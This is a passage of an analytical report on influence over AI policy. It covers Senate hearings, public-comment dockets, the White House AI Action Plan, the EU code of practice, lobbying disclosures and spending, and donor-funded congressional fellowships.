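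Affiliation is also a poor guide to what a witness wanted. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, so the generous count puts one of the best-known advocates of caution on the industry's side. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, came to criticise it.

Leach found that industry witnesses often gave three accounts of AI, which senators shared. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped to help with climate change and cancer but admitted that its systems could not do so yet. Leach points out that senators tended to drop such qualifications. For example, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

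According to the second account, nobody could stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third account tied AI to American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one.

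These accounts made some remedies look unreasonable. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Altman wanted any new law to exempt small companies, open-source developers and researchers.

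Leach's evidence that industry supplied these ideas is thin. Booker used the genie image at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach also gives examples without counting how often each account came up. A senator who rejects a pause may still want strict rules. Blumenthal made his remark while comparing AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, and in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced models.

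The fourth hearing, on journalism, had no witness from an AI company. Three of its four witnesses represented media businesses, and the other was a journalism professor. Legislators will invite different experts when they define a hearing by the people AI affects rather than by the technology, although most of the witnesses here still spoke for an industry.

### Evidence in public comments

Public comments are open to people who would not be invited to testify before the Senate. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must normally ask for comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information, which invite comments before any rule exists.

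Some scholars fear that companies can get what they want from hearings and consultations through "information capture", supplying so much technical material that officials come to depend on them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 dockets, the files that hold a proposed rule or request and the comments on it. All were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

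The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. Their results therefore leave out most members of the public who commented.

They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They tested the model on 101 documents they had marked up by hand. It found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The team sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites.

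Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare commenters at equal length. The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. The first column of figures below multiplies that number by the model's ratio for each of the other groups.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles, compared with business | Legal sources, compared with business |
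| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times | no clear difference |
| Civil-society group | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| University | 9.6 | about 8 times | no clear difference |

According to the paper's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cite significantly more research and legal sources than businesses do. This is true of all three groups for research, but only civil-society groups clearly cite more legal sources than businesses. Trade associations cite the most legal sources of any group. Companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

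Companies' comments contain less technical evidence than other people's, which suggests that companies aren't swamping regulators with it. Companies aren't unusual in citing their own work either. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil-society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. For these reasons Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone produce capture. They add that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, testimony and the media.

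This is a fair reading of the citations, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes how its own model behaved in testing may have nothing to cite, yet an official may find the description more useful than ten references. The researchers also call civil-society groups "honest brokers", who broaden the choices before officials, because they cite many kinds of source. But a campaign group can cite research, statutes and government reports that all support the one policy it wants.

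Tran and colleagues also do not know what officials did with the evidence, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Studies of American rulemaking as a whole disagree about what officials do with the evidence they receive. *DOCKET* (2026), which used language models to assess agencies' replies, found that agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When an agency agreed, wording from the comment appeared in the rule 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent when it disagreed.

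Alexander Love is less hopeful. Tran and colleagues describe his study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court. Other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that businesses have more influence over final rules than most commenters, so a group can submit better-documented comments and still lose.

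### Requests to the White House and the plan that followed

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and received 10,068 responses in just over five weeks. This was a request for information, so the White House had no duty to answer them. The request was also worded to favour one side. According to NITRD, the federal office that published the responses, the plan was meant to ensure that burdensome requirements did not hamper private innovation.

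About 93 per cent of the responses came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Most of these were short and hostile to AI, and about 95 per cent concerned copyright. The institute used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations. Academic bodies concentrated on basic science and infrastructure, advocacy groups on civil rights and intellectual property, and think tanks on security and export controls. Developers of the most advanced models avoided discussing civil rights and evidence of risks.

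Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to classify the rest. They found that companies mostly wanted light regulation and one federal law to replace state laws, while civil society wanted accountability, fairness and ways for injured people to seek redress. Among the companies, Anthropic asked the government to require tests of powerful models if evidence showed critical national-security risks, whereas Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, objected to rules "based on speculative fear".

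The "civil society" category is too broad to support any percentage. It includes every individual, all trade associations, and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase whose main business is not technology. The close reading of named submissions is more useful, because a reader can compare what each organisation asked for with *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025.

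| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, venture capital firms | No such law, but agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
| More power and infrastructure for data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, many other organisations | Yes, with faster permits |
| Compulsory tests for national-security risks | Anthropic | A government role in evaluating the risks, but no duty on companies |
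| Computing power for researchers | Academic organisations | Yes, in partnership with technology companies |
| Bias audits with legal force | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | No, and an instruction to delete references to diversity from the government's AI risk framework |
| National privacy law | Many organisations | No |

Google and OpenAI wanted to train models on copyrighted works, and a newspaper chain and members of Hollywood objected, Andrews reported in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. The plan never mentioned copyright, although nearly all the individuals who commented had raised it, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in his speech launching the plan, President Trump said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, which was close to the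 companies' position.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses topic modelling to compare the letters with the plan. It concludes that the plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

None of this shows that the companies' letters influenced the plan. Before it asked for comments, the administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, and the plan quotes a speech against "onerous regulation" that Vice President Vance gave in Paris a month before the deadline. Some of the plan's priorities, such as its campaign against "woke AI", had little support among the organisations that wrote in, according to IAPP. Companies and the White House probably already agreed on much of the rest. Better evidence of influence would be a specific proposal that first appeared in a submission,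 contradicted what officials had been saying, and then appeared in the plan.

Advocates of caution did gain something from the plan, which has sections on research into controlling AI, on evaluating models and on preventing biological attacks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the plan's 30 sections by main aim. In its table, 16 fall under industrial policy, seven under safety and security, five under national security and two under civil and human rights.

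The scores for how closely each section matches each aim are more informative than the labels. All seven "safety and security" sections score higher on national security than on safety. One of the two civil-rights sections directs the government to buy only from developers whose models are free of "ideological bias", which is not what the civil-rights groups had in mind. Safety proposals seem to have done best where officials could treat them as defence against foreign enemies.

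### Meetings by invitation

A private meeting gives its organisers more control than a hearing or a consultation does. In autumn 2023 Senator Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine private "AI Insight Forums". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman attended the first. So did union leaders, the civil-rights advocate Maya Wiley and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Senators including Hawley and Elizabeth Warren objected that the companies should have answered questions in public.

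Chief executives made the headlines, but they were not the only guests at the forums, which critics called a gathering of chief executives. The forums' privacy mattered more than the guest list because, without a public transcript, nobody can repeat Leach's analysis to find out whether senators took up the executives' arguments or Raji's.

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Just before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the letter, which the Trades Union Congress helped organise, they complained that the summit focused on remote dangers and excluded the workers and communities already affected by AI.

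The government had invited some civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on present harms. It had also invited the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which warn that AI could cause human extinction. So the dispute was partly about which groups it invited and partly about the agenda's focus on the most advanced models.

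The European Union ran a much larger process to draft a code of practice for its AI Act, explaining how developers of general-purpose models could meet their obligations. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting, which lasted from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Bengio was one of the chairs. This role brought academics as close to making a decision as they have come in any of these settings.

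Even so, the model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil society had no comparable access. The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. The final code requires them to assess four specified risks in every case, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons, but not discrimination. Experts worried about catastrophe and groups worried about bias could both take part, but the experts had more success.

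*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared government consultations on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach and design. In Australia, individuals supplied 36 per cent of responses, firms 24 per cent, and universities and think tanks about 15 per cent. When a working group in California published a draft on advanced AI and invited comments from a wide range of experts, it received just over 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

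### Why academics and civil-society groups struggle

Lack of access, the obvious explanation, fits civil-society groups better than academics. Leach's table lists no current civil-society witness, and the British letter came from groups that felt excluded. But academics made up a third of the Senate witnesses and led the drafting in Brussels. Bengio and Russell testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed a pause, so an advocate can have excellent access and still fail to get a remedy taken seriously.

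Citation counts only partly show how much money and staff matter. Civil-society groups evidently know how to write a well-researched submission, but they may not be able to keep taking part. A small charity that produces one excellent comment may have nobody free to attend the next four meetings. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments in Tran and colleagues' sample, more than any other group, and trade associations sent additional comments on their behalf.

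The schedule for drafting the EU code probably put a particular strain on small groups. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft, and the comment period for the second ran over Christmas. A group with one specialist has to choose which chapter to read in that time, unlike a company with a policy department in Brussels. This is inferred from the timetable, and a proper test would compare how many comments each group filed in short and long consultations.

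In the American dockets, 42 per cent of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review when the commenter cited them. Commenters of every type cited preprints at similar rates once the researchers allowed for length and organisation. Delays in publishing therefore don't keep new findings from officials, which counts against the simplest version of the common claim that academic research is too slow for AI policy. Officials might still wait years for some studies, such as those of how AI affects children's learning, because researchers have to follow the children as they grow older.

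Companies also know things that outsiders can't find out, such as how a model behaved before release. This could explain why legislators keep inviting executives who have an obvious interest in the outcome. Legislators can also get some of this knowledge from former insiders, as they did in the last of the six Senate hearings, where the witnesses included Saunders and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. But there are few former insiders, and their knowledge goes out of date. If companies' influence comes from private knowledge, academics should become more influential wherever the law makes developers disclose test results. Researchers could check this by comparing witness lists and the wording of bills before and after such a law takes effect.

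Companies' private knowledge explains only part of their influence. They have no special expertise on whether a rejected job applicant should have a right of appeal, and lawyers and civil-rights groups probably know more about it. Companies still got what they wanted on many such questions in the Action Plan, so political agreement with the White House must have mattered too.

Division among industry's critics explains less of their limited influence than it first appears, because industry was divided too. Academics, advocacy groups and think tanks asked the White House for different things, and many individuals asked only for protection for artists. But companies disagreed about compulsory testing and other issues. Meta wanted the government to encourage open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some models. The companies still shared a few demands that the government was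 happy to meet, such as more infrastructure, while their critics had none.

Academics also did better than the usual complaint suggests when they asked for resources. Their organisations requested research funding and computing power, and the plan promised wider access to companies' computing, models and data. The White House listened to universities as suppliers of science and workers, but it gave much less to scholars who wanted limits on the companies, who may well work at the same universities.

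The complaint that critics propose remedies officials can't use has some merit in the case of the pause. A single senator cannot bring one about, and most of the people who fear losing a race would be satisfied only if China agreed to it too. DAIR's idea that communities should help decide what researchers build is also hard to write into a bill.

But many of the rejected requests were specific. The Leadership Conference asked for regular bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for public notice and comment before government agencies buy AI systems. New York City already requires audits of automated hiring tools, so officials who wanted to require audits would have had a legal text to start from. The more likely obstacle to these requests was that the administration had set out to remove rules of this kind.

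## What lobbying registers show

Lobbyists phone, email and visit policymakers in private, and American law requires them to report some of this contact. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file a report every quarter. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* describes the filings as a record of who lobbied, for whom, on what and at what cost. Filers also list the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted, but not the individual legislators or officials.

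Adding up lobbying reports can count the same money twice. In 2025 lobbying firms reported $2.81 billion in fees and organisations reported $3.34 billion for their own lobbying, about $6.2 billion in total. But an organisation's own figure should already include what it paid to firms, so LegiList counts only the larger of the two figures for each organisation and gets a total of $5.33 billion.

### What a filing leaves out

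Lobbying filers name an issue but don't have to state the client's position on it. Nvidia and Anthropic both listed export controls in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell its AI chips to China, while Anthropic has publicly argued for tight limits on such sales. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline. When Anthropic listed export controls again in its next filing, it could have meant China's access to chips, its own models, or both.

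Filers also report one sum for each client every quarter, without dividing it among issues. They choose from a fixed list of broad issues such as taxes or defence, and mention AI in a free-text box. Any total for AI lobbying therefore depends on how an analyst divides the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

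Lobbying registers miss much informal contact. People don't have to register if lobbying makes up less than a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive can talk to the president over dinner without anyone reporting it. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison all have seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Lobbying filings probably won't include what they say there.

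### Counting lobbyists and clients

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying filings from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The number of lobbyists they found was flat until 2022 and then grew quickly. Nine in ten of those found in 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–2025 |
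| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbyists who reported AI work | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 | +168% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 | +237% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 | +265% |
| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 12,913 | 13,028 | 13,699 | +8% |

The 3,570 lobbyists in 2025 were 26 per cent of the 13,699 registered that year, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

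The number of pairs grew faster than the number of lobbyists because AI lobbyists had more clients on average, 1.71 in 2025 compared with 1.26 in 2022 (1,672 divided by 1,332). Someone who lobbies on AI for a chipmaker, a hospital chain and a newspaper counts once in the first row and three times in the third. The number of lobbyists grew 2.68-fold and the number of clients per lobbyist 1.36-fold, which multiply to the 3.65-fold growth in pairs.

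AI lobbying grew mainly because more organisations took it up. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of organisations lobbying on AI has more than tripled. The average number of AI lobbyists per client rose only slightly, from 5.5 in 2022 to 6.0 in 2025.

The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the whole profession grew by only 1,036. More than half of the increase must therefore have come from AI's spread within the existing profession.

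The 26 per cent also does not measure how much work lobbyists did on AI. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year, in a filing mostly about hospital payments, counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Bloomberg Government's $130 million is less than 5 per cent of the fees that firms reported to the register for 2025. The comparison is rough, since the two sources may not count fees in the same way, but it suggests that AI is a small part of most of these lobbyists' work.

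The search could also miss some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a company that lobbies for data centres but writes only "energy infrastructure".

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, or 82 per cent. The rest had clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The 30 clients with the most lobbyists were all corporate, as were 91 of the top 100.

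### What companies and their critics spend

The table gives Issue One's figures for the second quarter of 2026, with subjects each company listed in its filings during the first half of the year.

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 | Subjects listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | nearly $6 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | Children's safety online, copyright, chips, workforce training |
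| Microsoft | about $3 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, defence procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

The largest spenders also lobby Washington on the widest range of issues, so the ranking is a poor guide to who lobbies hardest on AI. Meta, for example, would need lobbyists on children's safety even if it had never built a language model.

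Reported spending also varies with the counting method. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter, far below Issue One's figure for its parent company, Alphabet. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) points out that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. An analyst who looks up only Google will miss the others.

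The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending has grown. Anthropic's rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Meta spent $7.1 million in early 2026, about $900,000 less than a year before.

The same pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*) and almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier and 23 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by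 the watchdog Project On Government Oversight.

POGO's figure of 23 per cent is a safer measure of the rise than a comparison between this $7.5 million and the table, because it compares two quarters counted in the same way. The three companies' sums in the table add up to $4.4 million, which would make the rise 70 per cent. POGO's 23 per cent implies that it counted about $6.1 million for the second quarter, so the two groups must be adding up different things. POGO may include fees to outside firms that Issue One treats as part of each company's own total.

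Public Citizen counted lobbyists rather than money for AI safety and civil-society groups. Groups that campaign for caution must account for well under 18 per cent of the pairs, because that share also includes unions and universities, and a university may list AI only because it wants research funding.

Tax law also limits what such groups can spend. An American charity that opts for a fixed ceiling may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, slightly less than OpenAI spent in the first three months of 2026. A charity can set up a sister organisation that lobbies without this ceiling, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible.

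### Companies on opposite sides

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in 2026. As Munis describes them, OpenAI's preferred bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability even if a model killed or seriously injured 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. If Anthropic's federal lobbying on safety standards follows its public position, an AI company has one of the larger budgets for lobbying in favor of binding safety rules.

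Companies are also divided over preemption of state AI laws, though less evenly. *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for it. Anthropic's absence from the list is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the company's support for state legislation in Illinois.

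Many corporate clients don't build AI. Software and services companies had 1,448 of the 5,016 corporate pairs, or 29 per cent. Media and entertainment had 434, finance had 382, and defence, which overlaps with other categories, had 259. The American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Nvidia, and the drug industry's association had 30.

These clients' aims often differ from those of AI developers. A film company may want to stop developers from training models on its films, and a hospital may want to know who is liable when diagnostic software makes a mistake. The categories are also imprecise, since "media" includes Meta and Google as well as Netflix and News Corp, and "finance" includes Andreessen's firm. So the fact that 82 per cent of the lobbying was corporate does not show that 82 per cent of it supported the acceleration narrative.

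The range of clients puts present-harm critics at a disadvantage. A hospital association and a software company may disagree about who should pay for a mistake, but both have lobbyists present when legislators discuss it, while the patients are less likely to have one.

### Registers in Brussels and London

Organisations on the European Union's transparency register declare roughly how much they spend on lobbying each year, and senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups that complained about the drafting of the EU's code of practice, compile these records. Both groups want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, but others can check their counts against the register.

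Google, Apple and Amazon each met officials of the Parliament and the Commission more often than any individual European company did, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Kitson concludes that the American companies have more influence. The meetings show only that they have more access, and the count covers all their business in Brussels, including competition cases and app stores, not just AI. European companies may also prefer to lobby their own national governments, and the Commission's logs don't cover those meetings.

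The European logs are still better than the American filings for tracing access, because each log entry has a date, an official and a subject. A researcher can find out whether a company met the people drafting a rule in the month before they changed it. The American filings would show only that the company contacted the Commerce Department at some point in the quarter.

Britain discloses less about lobbyists than either. Its statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, and it doesn't record spending. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings but usually give only a few words about what the minister discussed.

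### Connecting lobbying with a decision

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't support this. Lobbying grew while Congress failed to pass major AI rules, but companies also hire lobbyists because legislators are proposing rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so lobbying would have grown even if it had no effect.

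Companies may also lobby more when they are losing. Anthropic's record spending in early 2026 came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and its second-quarter record coincided with the export controls. A researcher who compared spending with success across companies might therefore wrongly conclude that lobbying hurts the companies that do it.

Heavy spending on lobbying does not reliably bring success. Eight large companies spent $36 million in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (2025), as the industry pushed for Congress to block state AI laws. Congress refused, but in December President Trump issued an executive order with a similar aim.

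Nvidia's success with chip exports looks more like influence. The Trump administration approved sales of its AI chips to China, and legislators dropped restrictions on such sales from a defence bill. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that one of Nvidia's lobbying firms had described its work only as issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". That description doesn't show whether the firm asked for either decision, or whether the officials would have made the same decisions anyway.

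Stronger evidence of influence would start with the text of a draft bill. Issue One says that Meta tried to insert wording into a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry complete immunity from certain lawsuits. To show influence in such a case, a researcher would need the draft before and after the change, a dated document in which the company proposed the wording, and some sign that the sponsors had not already planned it. Even then, a legislator might have been responding to election money rather than to the lobbyist. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms.

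A single case might still be a coincidence, so researchers would also have to compare many provisions, including ones that companies opposed without success. Some states' records make this easier. Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, requires lobbyists to say whether a client supports, opposes or is only monitoring a bill. Researchers could match those positions to each amendment and check whether the text moved towards the positions of the clients with the most lobbyists, or towards the side that the governor already favoured.

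## Funding of think tanks, fellowships and research

Donors can influence policymakers without lobbying them, by paying for the experts and research that policymakers rely on. Little of this spending has to appear in a lobbying register. A foundation, company or investor can pay a think tank to write reports, a university to hire researchers, or a training programme to prepare specialists for government jobs. Some of those specialists then work in legislators' offices and federal agencies, where they draft briefings, questions for hearings and the text of bills. Many stay in government after the donor stops paying.

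Congress is short of AI specialists. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Committee staff know more, and they prepare briefings that each member's own staff adapt. Founders Pledge, in its recommendation to donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says that less than 1 per cent of people who finish a doctorate in AI go into government. An office that takes a donor-funded fellow gets a full-time specialist without paying for one.

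Fellows can influence an office even if nobody tells them what to say. Suppose a senator asks a fellow for three questions to put to the head of an AI company. Depending on their specialty, the fellow might suggest asking how the company would shut down a model that had copied itself to outside computers, or how often its hiring software rejects disabled applicants. Both are good questions, but the senator may never learn which ones the fellow left out.

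### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

The most disputed fellowship began at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

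In January 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 to a technology policy fellowship, according to its grant record. It listed 15 fellows in the first class, all working on AI or biosecurity, so the grant came to about $190,000 per fellow. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described its fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, learning how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for one or two years.

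In October 2023, Politico published an investigation of the fellowship, which Lazzaro (2023) summarises in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The investigation found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

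Critics said the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, is married to Anthropic's president. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said any limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

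Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that rules for the most advanced models would do the opposite, because they would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller ones. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. He said fellows and their hosts choose the work, which has included auditing AI tools for fairness. He also said some former employees of AI companies criticize those companies.

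Zwetsloot addresses the suspicion that donors give fellows instructions, but not the donor's choice of which expertise to fund. Open Philanthropy lists the first grant under biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced AI". A foundation worried about discrimination might have trained employment lawyers instead, and Congress would have received different advice even if no donor had instructed the fellows.

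A list of placements is not enough evidence for the critics' first charge. Blumenthal proposed licences for AI developers while a fellow worked in his office, but Altman had publicly suggested licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. ChatGPT had also made many legislators curious about AI, independently of any foundation.

### The network since 2023

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to train and place 35 fellows in 2026, its largest class. It had already placed more than 80 since 2022, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The institute also runs a part-time course in AI policy careers, with grants of up to $100,000 per person. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the latest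 salaries as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023.

The programme is small compared with the thousands of lobbyists who report work on AI, but its fellows work in policymakers' offices, so they don't have to request meetings as lobbyists do.

Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. According to the article, Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told the newspaper that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an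 interest.

The Washington Examiner also describes the case that comes closest to linking a fellow to a bill. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

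Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow, because national-security conservatives want such limits for their own reasons. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, it set out Banks's position without changing policy. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but legislators later dropped it.

Payroll records can prove access by showing that a donor's money put a particular person in a particular office. They don't show what that person wrote, whether the legislator used it, or what another aide would have written. Offices that ask for an AI specialist are probably interested in AI already, so those that got a fellow are better compared with those that wanted one and failed to get one than with all other offices. If fellows influence their hosts, the offices that got one should afterwards ask more about catastrophic risk in hearings and sponsor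 more bills on it than the offices that didn't.

Opponents of the caution narrative now use its funding against it. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that organisations warning about AI had backing from Anthropic's allies. The same month, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

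The attacks could work whether or not the warnings are sound, because a Republican senator may decide that a Horizon fellow is no longer worth the trouble.

### Investors and executives in government

Advocates of rapid development have less need of fellowships, because President Trump gave several people from the technology industry senior posts of their own.

| Appointee | Earlier work | Post |
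| --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House "AI czar", since stepped down |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House senior policy adviser on AI |
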